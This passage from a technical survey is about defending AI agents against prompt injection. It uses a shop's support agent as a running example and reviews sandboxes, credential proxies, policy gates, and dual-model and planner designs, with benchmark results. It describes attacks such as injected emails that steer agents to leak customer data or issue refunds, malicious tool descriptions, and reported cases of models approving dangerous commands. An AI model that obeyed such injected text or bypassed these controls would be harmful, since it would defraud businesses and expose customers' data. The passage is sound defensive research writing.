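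The most important difference concerns privileges. Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, whom Chase quotes, points out that no part of an agent inside a sandbox can have more privileges than its shell tool. If the agent's web-search tool can reach the whole internet, so can any program the model writes, because both run in the same place. Similarly, if the support agent runs inside the sandbox, a steered program could bypass the refund function's checks and use the payment key directly. With the sandbox as a tool, refunds can be issued only through the function. OpenAI's software for building agents uses the same division. In *Sandbox Agents*, the application handles the loop, approvals and saved state, and the sandbox handles files and commands.

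There are reasonable arguments for running the whole agent in a sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* notes that a sandbox doesn't fully protect a system if code inside it can reach a helper tool that runs outside. NemoClaw, which launches the entire agent in a sandbox, avoids most such gaps. An outer sandbox would also have limited the damage from some of the flaws in LangGraph's checkpoint loader, which let an attacker's code run in the agent's own process rather than in its Python tool.

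The shop can combine the two ideas by running the orchestration layer in a container with only the files and connections it needs, and sending model-written Python code to a second sandbox that has none of the orchestration layer's credentials. This costs more to operate, but an attacker who controls that code has to break out of the second sandbox before reaching the process that can pay out money, and that process is itself confined.

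### What a steered agent can do inside

Neither arrangement prevents prompt injection. LangChain's sandbox guide warns that an attacker who influences the agent's input can make it run any command inside the sandbox, where the agent has full control. gVisor's *Security Model* states that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture," and gVisor's developers note that any exploited program keeps access to everything the operator has given its sandbox.

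Suppose a shop copies a month of orders into the sandbox so that the agent can answer a customer's question about delivery times. An injected email could make the model write a program that reads every customer's address and sends the list to an outside server. Even a perfect virtual machine would run this program, because it never attacks the kernel. The shop could prevent the leak by supplying only that customer's orders or by blocking the sandbox's network access.

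This example has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta's Rule of Two advises against letting an agent with all three act without human approval or another reliable check. A support agent needs some of each to do its job, so a sandbox doesn't remove any of them completely, as Verma concedes. It can reduce how much private data a program can reach and how many places the program can send it.

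If every customer shares one sandbox, an attacker's program can also leave behind a changed file or package for another customer's later session. LangChain creates a new sandbox for each conversation by default, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also recommends one per session, destroyed afterward. LangChain also offers a shared sandbox to save time, since installed packages and files persist between conversations. Starting each new sandbox from a shared snapshot saves much of that time without carrying one customer's files into another's session.

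### Limits on the network

A program that can't reach the network can't send data out directly, so blocking all connections is best whenever the task allows it. The shop's calculations need only the numbers the agent supplies. Other tasks need some network access, for example to download a package.

LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* describes the network controls in its commercial LangSmith sandboxes. Sandboxed code can contact any public hostname unless the customer or LangSmith restricts it. To protect internal services, LangSmith always blocks connections to cloud-metadata addresses and, with a few exceptions, to private addresses. By default, it also limits customers without an enterprise plan to an allow-list of package repositories, GitHub and the main model providers. Customers can set their own allow-list or deny-list if LangSmith doesn't impose one.

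An allow-list is much safer than a deny-list because a forgotten entry blocks a connection instead of permitting it, which is the reasoning behind fail-safe defaults. LangSmith compares each entry with the destination as the program wrote it, so denying a range of IP addresses doesn't block a hostname that resolves to one of them.

An allow-list controls only the destination. GitHub hosts both the shop's code and everyone else's, so permission to contact GitHub doesn't ensure that data goes to the shop's account. Rules that specify the request type and exact path are more precise. Sandlock describes such rules as a useful level of control for agents and notes that common isolation tools don't provide them.

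### Credentials outside the sandbox

LangChain advises developers never to put secrets in a sandbox, even short-lived ones, because a steered agent can read and send out anything it can access. It recommends keeping each credential in a tool that runs outside the sandbox. The model requests the tool by name, and the tool checks the request, uses the credential and returns only the result. This arrangement already protects the shop's payment key when the sandbox is a tool.

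Some programs must call an outside service themselves, such as a script that downloads from a private code repository. For these, an authenticating proxy, a server on the outgoing network path, can add the credential after the request has left the sandbox. In LangSmith it works as follows:

1. The program sends an ordinary request, with a placeholder where the key would go if the software insists on having one.
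2. The proxy, which runs outside, decrypts the request. It can do this because LangSmith sets up the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate.
3. It compares the destination, and optionally the path and certain headers, with the customer's rules.
4. If a rule matches, it inserts the real credential and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.

In 2026 several companies documented similar systems. Cloudflare described its version in April in *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026). Deno's *Security* explains that its sandboxes contain credential placeholders, which Deno replaces only in requests to approved hosts. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy on the user's own machine that overwrites the authentication header. LangChain's sandbox guide still says the approach is not widely available, and support varies between providers.

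A proxy lets the model's API key stay outside the sandbox, which weakens one of Chase's objections to putting the agent inside. Campos's objection still stands, because a program written by a steered model can send the same requests as the agent's own code, and the proxy will authenticate both. Like LangChain's run context, a proxy hides a key but doesn't prevent its misuse.

For that reason, a proxy suits credentials whose misuse would do limited harm, such as read-only access to one repository. It would be a poor way to provide the payment key, because the proxy could restrict the program to the payment service's refund path, but only the refund function can check a refund against the shop's order records.

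LangChain describes precautions for developers who put secrets in a sandbox anyway: human approval of every tool call, a restricted network, narrow and short-lived credentials, and monitoring of outgoing traffic. It still calls this setup unsafe because an inventive attacker might get past both the filters and the reviewer.

### Results that come back out

Finally, output passes from the sandbox to the shop's server. LangChain tells developers to treat everything produced inside the sandbox as untrusted input, including the text a program prints. That text enters the next prompt, so a program influenced by one email can print new instructions for the model. The sandbox doesn't stop these instructions because they take effect outside it.

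Files copied out of the sandbox need the same care. In Deep Agents, the model's file tools operate inside the sandbox, while separate upload and download functions let the developer's code move files across the boundary. A downloaded report is harmless as long as the server handles it only as data. Even if the sandbox has no flaws, loading the report as a pickle runs the attacker's code on the server that holds the payment key, and displaying it as an active web page may run a script in an employee's browser.

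A result can also be well formed but wrong. If the shop's agent runs Python code to calculate a partial refund and the program prints 80, the server can confirm that the output is a number, but an attacker who has steered the model can make the program print any number. The refund function should recalculate the amount from the order record.

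## Limiting what each tool call may do

The support agent's Python code runs in a sandbox, but the agent issues refunds through a function outside the sandbox, with a key that works on every order. The shop can limit which refunds a steered model obtains by narrowing the agent's permissions, checking each request before it takes effect, or both.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

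The operating system had correctly confirmed that the compiler could write to that directory. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to specify which it was using. Hardy calls the compiler a "confused deputy", meaning a privileged program misled into using its authority for someone else.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call the underlying condition "ambient authority", meaning that a program exercises authority without selecting it. On Unix, for example, a program opens a file by giving its name, and the request succeeds if the program's account has permission. The code can therefore use anything its process has permission to access, no matter who suggested the name.

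The refund function has the same weakness, because it uses the shop's payment key to refund any order whose number the model took from a stranger's email.

A capability is an unforgeable permission that identifies a resource and authorizes its use. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file and receives another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer who has no access to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler, and so can't send the debugging output there by supplying the file's name.

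The shop could build something similar. After verifying a customer's account, the orchestration layer would create a refund object for each of that customer's orders, store the objects in a table for that conversation, and give the model short labels for them, such as "order 1". A steered model could output any label, but only those in the table would lead to a refund. This has the same effect as checking the account number inside the refund function, but programmers don't have to repeat the check in every new tool. Miller and colleagues also describe handing out a go-between object that its creator can later disconnect, which would let the shop withdraw a permission as soon as it has issued a refund.

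Capabilities limit the damage a confused model can do, but they don't make it less confused. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, whereas language models are "inherently confusable". David C recommends giving a model only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing, a rule taken from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The shop's customers can view their own orders and request refunds, but they can't issue refunds. Under this rule, an agent reading a customer's email could therefore request a refund but not issue one. A shop that lets the agent pay small refunds immediately accepts some risk of fraud in return for faster service.

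### A gate between the request and its execution

A policy gate is code that checks each tool call before it runs. Bhattarai and Vu divide the process into three steps. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, with typed parameters. The gate then computes σ(action, parameters, context), which is either "allow" or "deny". The context includes facts from trusted code, such as the customer's verified identity. If the result is "allow", another piece of trusted code makes the call.

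The gate doesn't process the email, so the email's wording can't change how the gate applies its rules. The email can still influence the parameters, because the model may copy an order number or an amount from it.

Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that no model output can cause a denied action if the gate is deterministic, correctly implemented and impossible to bypass. The theorem follows almost directly from these assumptions, but it identifies what a developer has to verify. It doesn't establish that the gate's rules are the right ones.

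Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested whether models can limit their own actions by instructing Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times. Together they permitted dangerous operations in 78.1% of decisions. However, Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that an agent working alone would approve its own request. The prompt had told the models to ask for approval, so this figure is a poor guide to systems where a person answers the request.

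The models' five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, even at the lowest randomness setting. A rule written in ordinary code gives the same answer to the same request, so the shop can test it once and rely on the result.

### Progent's rules for tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, provide a small language for such rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. In simplified notation, the shop might write:

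```
forbid refund when not (amount <= 200)
allow  refund when order in [1041, 1077] and amount <= 80
allow  lookup when order in [1041, 1077]
```

Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and refuses any call that matches neither. When it refuses a call, it can stop the agent, prompt the user or return an error message so that the model can try another way to do its task. Developers can add Progent to a LangChain agent as middleware, a component that LangChain runs between the model and its tools.

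Different tasks need different permissions, so Progent has a model write a policy from the user's request before the agent retrieves any outside content. The model then proposes changes as results arrive. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list says to post a summary of recent mail to Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes letting the agent read mail and post to Slack. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model may propose permission for that too.

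Progent checks each proposed policy change by comparing *A*(*P*), the set of tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, with *A*(*P*′), the set that the new policy *P*′ allows. If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the new policy allows nothing that the current one refuses, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval. Progent makes the comparison with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula. The solver looks for a call that *P*′ would allow and *P* would refuse.

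A fooled model therefore can't silently give the agent new powers. But posting to Slack and forwarding the inbox would both expand the agent's powers, and the solver can't determine which one the user wants. The approver, which may be a person or a fixed setting, makes that decision.

On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing utility. On ASB, another benchmark of agent attacks, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests simulated a careless user by approving every expansion, so the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to the results, which show how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. The first policy, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. A careful human reviewer reduced it to zero, and only 6% of updates needed a decision.

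Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks aimed at the policy-writing model, which raised the attack success rate only slightly. The result is encouraging, but these attacks were far less demanding than the adaptive attacks that defeated other defences. Progent can't stop an attack that needs only permitted calls, such as text that persuades an agent to book one hotel instead of another. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their tests.

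### Rules about sequences of actions

Two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. The shop might let its agent read customers' emails and send messages to suppliers, but want approval whenever reading an email leads to sending a message. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, where a central policy applies to every program and users can't override it.

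SEAgent has the operator label each agent, tool and retrieval database with security attributes. At runtime, it builds a graph of how information moves between them, compares paths in the graph with the policy, and then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. Other systems label individual values instead of whole components, which permits more precise rules.

The graph is especially useful when agents work together. Suppose the shop has a mail agent without payment rights and a refund agent with them. An injected email could make the mail agent ask the refund agent for a payment, turning the refund agent into a confused deputy. A gate that checked only whether the refund agent may issue refunds would allow the payment, whereas SEAgent traces the request back through both agents.

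SEAgent stopped every attack in its benchmark tests, and agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action outside the minimum set that the user's request requires. They acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance, so SEAgent's rules have to approximate it. The rules suited the attacks in those benchmarks, but a new deployment would need its own labels and rules, which might fit less well.

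### Permissions tracked by a programming language

Progent and SEAgent make their decisions while the agent is running. TACIT, the system presented in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), instead checks a whole program before any of it runs. The agent writes its actions as Scala 3 code. An experimental feature of Scala 3 records in each value's type which capabilities the value can use, and the compiler rejects code that uses a capability its type doesn't declare.

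For example, a program that needs files requests a capability to access one folder and supplies a block of code to run with it. The capability expires when the block ends. A steered model might write a block that returns a function for reading a secret file later. That function's type would have to mention the capability, which has no meaning outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. Some checks can only happen while the program runs, such as whether a file path leads outside the folder.

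TACIT puts secret data in a wrapper called "Classified". A program can transform the contents only with a pure function, which holds no capabilities and so can't write a file or contact a server. The result stays wrapped. If the program prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents but the agent's model receives only a placeholder. The program can also have a separate, trusted model summarize a secret document, and that summary is also wrapped. The shop could store addresses this way, so a program could group them by region for an employee without revealing any to the agent's model.

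Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project that contained secrets. They gave each model 120 combinations of ordinary tasks and injected instructions, plus 11 prompts in which the user asked for secrets openly or by deception. With the wrapper, no secrets leaked. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two of the 11 direct attempts and MiniMax M2.5 in eight. The injection trials were a weak test of the wrapper, because even without it the injections succeeded only three times with MiniMax and never with Sonnet. The compiler is a better reason for confidence, because it applies the same rules whichever model wrote the code.

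Writing Scala did little harm to the agents' performance. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On a test of fixing real software bugs, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

The type system controls only code written in its language. If a program may start an external command, the type system cannot control what that command does, so Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox. A program could also leak a little information through how long it takes to run.

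### Separating the duties of proposing and approving

Accountants have long required that no one both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. Jing applies this separation of duties to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it, or requests approval. An executor, which holds the privileges, runs only what the gate has cleared. An auditor reviews the log afterward.

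Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once. The gate computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the file, and the executor recomputes it just before running the file. Jing added both rules after tests exposed flaws in earlier versions. An early version checked only the description of an action, so an attacker could have a harmless script approved and then replace its contents. In live tests, two of seven such replacements deleted a decoy file, and none did after the repair. Another version let an attacker reuse an old approval. The shop needs the same protection. If a manager approves a refund of 80 on order 1041, the executor should issue that refund once and do nothing else.

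Jing compared eight variants of the system on 313 cases, which included legitimate work, openly dangerous commands, disguised commands, tampering with approvals and deliberate faults. The attack success rates below cover the 117 disguised commands that were capable of running:

| Variant | Attack success | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
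| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, with the executor checking the file's bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The byte check made no difference to disguised commands, but it raised the share of tampering attempts that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. The sandbox accounts for the last large drop in attack success, so separating duties does not by itself explain the fall from 98.3% to 7.7%. The final version still permitted 23% of the openly dangerous operations, again counting requests for approval as permission.

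The figures for the sandboxed version come from a simulation. At first, the simulation refused 11 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 20.4%. Jing found that it had misclassified five read-only operations as writes, which left six refusals, or 11.1%. These six occurred because the gate allowed writes to a temporary folder but the sandbox did not.

To check the attack figure, Jing ran 94 of the disguised commands in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The match with the simulated rate of 7.7% is largely a coincidence, because the simulation had predicted 3.0% for those same 66 commands. It had also predicted that five of the 94 would succeed, but none of them was among the five that did.

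The total of five real successes also sounds more alarming than it is. Three deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, and a fourth was unreliable because of files the agent had left behind. The fifth was a genuine escape that deleted a file on another disk volume. The simulation missed it because it treated a sandbox that blocks writing outside the workspace as also blocking deletion there.

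The rerun gives better evidence that the sandbox is useful than that the 7.7% rate is exact. In 88 valid comparisons, 45 commands that the sandbox had stopped ran when it was turned off, and no command ran only with the sandbox on. The 7.7% is best treated as a rough estimate for one design on one Windows computer.

The auditor can only investigate refunds that appear in the log. When eight processes wrote to the log at once, 31% of the records were lost. Jing fixed this by making the processes take turns.

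### Who writes the policy

Developers know what their tools can do, but they can't foresee every task. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed, hand-written policies soon become inadequate because an agent's plans change as it learns new facts. Hand-written rules also accumulate mistakes. At Tymshare, the conditions for opening a file came to include 14 logical operators. According to Hardy, each new permission created security holes in previously secure programs, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The risk is lower for a narrow agent like the shop's, whose refund limits rarely change.

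Users know what they want done, but they may phrase it vaguely or approve a permission they don't understand. Progent derives the first policy from the user's request, which it treats as trustworthy. This is a more basic problem for the shop's support agent, which takes requests from strangers. A policy derived from a customer's email would let a possible attacker choose the agent's permissions, so the shop has to set the limits itself.

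A model can write a policy for each task in seconds, but it can misjudge what the task needs. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead Progent to relax its rules during an update. The solver now detects such a change, but detection helps only if the approver refuses the change.

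Progent can combine fixed rules from the developers with rules written by the model, giving the fixed rules priority. Whatever the developers forbid stays forbidden, and the model writes rules for the calls they left undecided. But a fixed "allow" rule also takes priority, so the model can't narrow it for a particular task. The shop's fixed rules should therefore be mainly prohibitions, such as a ceiling on refunds. Because Progent's conditions cover only a call's arguments, the refund function still has to compare the amount with the order record.

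### Human approval as a gate

Gates often refer difficult cases to a person, and a careful reviewer can understand circumstances that no rule covers. Progent reports an attack success rate of zero with human review, but this assumes that the reviewer never approves a malicious recipient.

Real reviewers are less reliable. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But in an Anthropic study that Hyrax and Hightower (2026) describe, people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands (143 of 1,053), while an automated classifier caught 89% of them. People also became less attentive during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50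 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The decline within a session is still hard to dismiss, and it matches what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The article also mentions a setting that turns off all permission requests, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Zhang and colleagues say more generally that people disable security measures they find too burdensome.

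The classifier is suited to reviewing the many requests that would otherwise go to a tired person, but it can't substitute for coded limits. It missed about one dangerous command in nine, and adaptive attackers have defeated other filters of this kind.

People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which Hyrax takes as a sign that they read plans carefully. This evidence is only suggestive, because some users probably reject plans because they disagree about how to do the work, not because they noticed a danger.

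In the shop, code should refuse improper refunds and approve small, clearly valid ones, so that a manager handles only a few large or unusual cases each day. The manager's screen should show the order, the price paid and any earlier refunds from the shop's own records, because a steered model could write a misleading summary. Requests the manager doesn't answer in time should be refused, as in Jing's system.

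## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text

Limits on tool calls reduce the harm that a model misled by injected instructions can do, but the model that chooses the calls still reads untrusted email. A stricter design uses a planner model, which chooses the tool calls and never sees untrusted text, and a reader model, which processes the email but has no tools. An instruction injected into the email can then steer only the reader, which cannot carry it out.

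### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison proposed this design in April 2023 in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, calling the model that plans "privileged" and the model that reads untrusted text "quarantined". A third component, the controller, is ordinary code in the orchestration layer. It runs the tools, calls both models and keeps all untrusted text in named variables, passing only the names to the privileged model.

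Suppose an employee of the shop asks the support agent to summarize the latest customer email:

1. The controller passes the employee's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email and for the result to be stored as VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email, stores it and tells the planner only that VAR1 is ready.
4. The planner asks the reader to summarize VAR1.
5. The controller puts the email's text into the reader's prompt and stores the reply as VAR2.
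6. The planner asks the controller to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the employee.

If the email contains an instruction to refund a different order, the summary may be wrong, but the instruction won't trigger a refund, because the planner never reads it and the reader can't call the refund function.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) represents an ordinary agent's choice of next action as *A* = π(*T*, *U*, *I*), where π is the model, *T* the trusted text, *U* the untrusted text and *I* the history of the run. A strictly separated planner chooses *A* = π(*T*, ∅, *I*′), where ∅ marks the absence of untrusted text and *I*′ is the planner's own history. As long as nothing from *U* enters *I*′, changing the email can't change the planner's choice.

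That condition is easy to break by accident. The shop's order lookup returns a delivery note that a customer wrote, so the controller has to store the note as a variable too. An error message may quote part of an email, and a saved conversation may bring back untrusted text days later. Willison worried most about this complexity, because a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection.

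Willison lets the controller pass the reader's reply to the planner only when the reader is choosing from a fixed set of categories and the controller has checked that the reply is exactly one of them. A free-text summary must never reach the planner, even after a second model has processed it, because that model's output can still contain an injected instruction.

### Which requests the support agent can still handle

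Like Progent, the pattern relies on the user being trustworthy, so the planner must take its instructions from an employee or from standing rules the developers wrote, not from customers' emails.

| Instruction to the planner | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize today's emails for an employee | Works | The controller shows the summary without the planner reading it |
| Send complaints about damage to the warehouse | Works | The reader picks a category, which the controller checks |
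| Reply to a question using the shop's returns policy | Works, but the sender can influence the reply | The planner sends the reader's draft unseen |
| Refund the order mentioned in the email | Runs, but the sender can influence which order | The planner passes on an order number it can't see |
| Do what the customer asks | Impossible | The planner would have to read the email to learn what to do |
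| Investigate a complaint, choosing each step from what the last message revealed | Impossible unless fixed categories are enough | The planner can't learn what the message revealed |

The last two instructions require actions that depend on untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes such tasks as a fundamental limitation of strict separation.

The replies and refunds in the middle of the table show a different weakness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that separating the models stops an attacker from controlling which actions happen, but that another defence is needed to stop the attacker from controlling the data in those actions. In the formal model in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), an injection against a dual-LLM agent can corrupt only the reader's answer, but that answer may depend on everything the reader received, including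 secrets. If the shop gave the reader every customer's orders as background for a reply, an injected email could make the reader copy those orders into the draft, which the planner would then send to the attacker.

As with a sandbox, the shop should supply only the relevant customer's records, and the refund function should keep its own checks. In April 2025, Willison acknowledged a flaw in the pattern and pointed to Google DeepMind's CaMeL as a way to address it. CaMeL also tracks where values come from.

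Injected text can also fool the person who reads the output. A summary might persuade an employee to paste private data into a website, or contain a link that sends the data out when clicked. Willison recommends displaying only links that match an allow-list. He calls the whole proposal "pretty bad" because it is hard to build, makes assistants less pleasant to use and still allows users to be tricked in these ways.

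### Six patterns and what they give up

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) include the dual-LLM pattern among six designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, and ask instead which restricted agents can. Their guiding principle is that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has taken it in.

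| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Requests that the developers didn't foresee | Which permitted action runs |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted text | Choosing later steps from earlier results | The arguments of planned calls |
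| Map-reduce | A separate model processes each document and returns a restricted answer | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents | The answer for the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles the reader's output only by name | Decisions that depend on the text's meaning | The contents of the variables |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program that calls tools and readers | Steps that the program didn't anticipate | The data that the program processes |
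| Context minimization | The system removes the user's message before composing the answer | Answers that respond to the user's exact words | The first step, which reads the message |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten example applications but do not measure attacks or utility. For one of them, a furniture shop's support chatbot, they suggest action selection and context minimization. The support agent could use both. A model would match each email to one of a few permitted requests, such as order status or a return. Code would look up the verified customer's order, and a second model call would write the reply from the order record, without the email in its prompt.

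This suits the shop better than the full dual-LLM pattern for routine messages, because an attacker who steers the model can only make it choose another permitted request. But a customer who explains that a broken vase was a wedding present will get a reply that doesn't acknowledge this, and an unusual request may get no useful reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect most applications to need a combination of patterns.

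A fixed plan also needs enforcement if the model that carries it out has tools and reads untrusted text. Dongol studies a monitor that withdraws tools during a run. He compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals nothing that the imaginary agent wouldn't also reveal to an attacker who chose suitable input. A computer-checked proof shows that an agent meets this standard if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection makes a single tool call, and it covers leaks but not harmful actions that reveal nothing.

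If an agent loses its sending tool only after reading an email and then a secret, an injected call can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool early enough to prevent this also stops the agent from answering the email. With the dual-LLM pattern, the planner can keep its tools for the whole run, so the agent can still reply.

Long tasks remain difficult, such as Hu and colleagues' example of an agent that repairs software, which has to run commands, study the failures and revise its ideas many times. A plan written in advance can't account for what the agent will learn, and a planner that sees only variable names can't use those findings to revise it. Their design lets the model that reads untrusted text pass short hints to the planner. They assume that a successful injection against a strong model needs more text than a hint can hold.

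### IsolateGPT and third-party apps

The shop's developers wrote all of its agent's tools. A general assistant such as ChatGPT may also run apps from outside developers. Each app has a description in ordinary language and some functions the model can call. If one model handles all the apps in the same context, text from one app can change how the model uses another.

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) runs each app in a "spoke" with its own process, model and memory. A central "hub" receives the user's request and chooses the apps. If an email app needs a file from a cloud drive, ordinary code in its spoke sends a request to the hub. Code in the hub passes the request to the drive's spoke once the user agrees, and each side checks that messages have the declared format. The permission dialog includes a warning if the request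 wasn't part of the hub's plan.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks with GPT-4 as the model. Without isolation, 20.2% succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission dialog, always with a warning. The outcome of those attacks depended on the user's answer, and the test involved no users, so 7.6% isn't an attack success rate. Some of them would probably succeed, because people often approve dangerous commands.

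Isolation didn't reduce scores on LangChain's tests of tasks that use apps, and it added less than 30% to the running time for about three quarters of the queries. Wu and colleagues excluded attacks that stay within one app, so an attacker could still use a malicious email to misuse the email app's own functions. They also assumed that someone had reviewed the apps' descriptions.

### Tool descriptions as a route to the planner

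A planner needs information about its tools to choose between them. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) examines tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. It explains that the model needs at least each tool's name, description and input schema, and can't verify any of them. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) attributes the resulting vulnerability to agents' implicit trust in tool descriptions while planning.

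This route bypasses the dual-LLM pattern because tool descriptions go straight to the planner. The shop is safe from this as long as its own developers write every description. If the shop adds a parcel-tracking tool from another company, that company's text enters the planner's prompt, perhaps in a new version that nobody at the shop has read.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, NDSS 2026) demonstrates this route against IsolateGPT's public implementation. In the paper's scenario, a user compares fares from two ride-hailing apps, one of them malicious. The malicious app's description led the hub's planner to leave the competitor out. In two further attacks, the app's output reached the model that manages execution in the hub. One made the model abandon the comparison, and the other made it report a false fare for the competitor.

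The first attack violates IsolateGPT's assumption that the descriptions are trustworthy. The other two are more damaging to its claims, because IsolateGPT was designed to stop a compromised app from affecting others. Wu and colleagues had tested a fare-changing attack in the same scenario and found that isolation stopped it. The apps ran in separate processes, but a model in the hub still read their output.

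### ACE's three stages

Li and colleagues designed ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, to remove both routes:

1. **Abstract plan.** A model reads only the user's request and, if needed, a trusted description of the setting. It invents the tools it would like to have, such as a fare calculator, with a type for each input and output. It then writes a short program that uses them. The model doesn't know which apps are installed, so no app can influence the program.
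2. **Concrete plan.** A model matches each invented tool to an installed app. It considers each pair separately, so one app's description can't argue for excluding another. Code then checks whether the program would send sensitive data to an app without clearance for it.
3. **Execution.** Ordinary code runs the program, with each app in its own container, and checks that every output has the declared type. No model reads an output to decide what to do next.

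In the fare comparison, the malicious app returned instructions where the program expected a number. ACE reported a type error for that app and the correct fare for its competitor. The malicious app could still have quoted a false price for its own rides.

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect injections, ACE didn't call the attacker's app in any of 1,054 cases. On ASB, it called the attacker's app three times in 2,000 trials, each time because the app suited the user's task and not because of the injection. These results confirm that the implementation follows the design, in which an injection can't add a call to a program that already exists. They provide little evidence about other kinds of harm, because the tests counted an attack as successful only if ACE called the attacker's app.

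The design reduces utility somewhat. ACE called the expected app in 83.6% of InjecAgent cases with GPT-4o, but in only about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5. On LangChain's tests, which check whether the final result is correct, it scored between 80% and 100% with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Queries in those tests took 11 to 21 seconds on average and cost between 1 and 55 cents with these two models. The cost rises with the number of apps because ACE has to compare more pairs.

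ACE handles only single requests and standalone apps, so it can't yet support a conversation that lasts several days. Its programs use a restricted form of Python. Li and colleagues offer no formal guarantee that their check catches every leak.

### Two agents with different access tokens

Willison's reader has no tools, so it can't look anything up. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) lets the reader use a few harmless ones. The trusted agent holds an access token with the user's full permissions. The reader, or untrusted agent, has no permissions by default, but a developer can give it a token for something limited, such as web search or one public folder. Services such as Google Drive already issue tokens with limited permissions, so the service itself can refuse a request that exceeds them.

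In Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), as in Willison's pattern, the trusted agent refers to untrusted data by an identifier. PFI adds an alert whenever the trusted agent tries to use such data in an operation that the untrusted agent couldn't perform itself. The alert shows the user the data, its source and the intended use. A second alert appears if the trusted agent requests to read untrusted text as instructions, which requires the user's approval.

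Kim and colleagues compared PFI with other designs on a modified version of AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. Besides injected instructions, their attacks included false information and phishing links:

| Design | Alerts per task | Tasks successfully attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 | 81.44% |
| IsolateGPT, rebuilt for the test | 0.04 | 72.16% |
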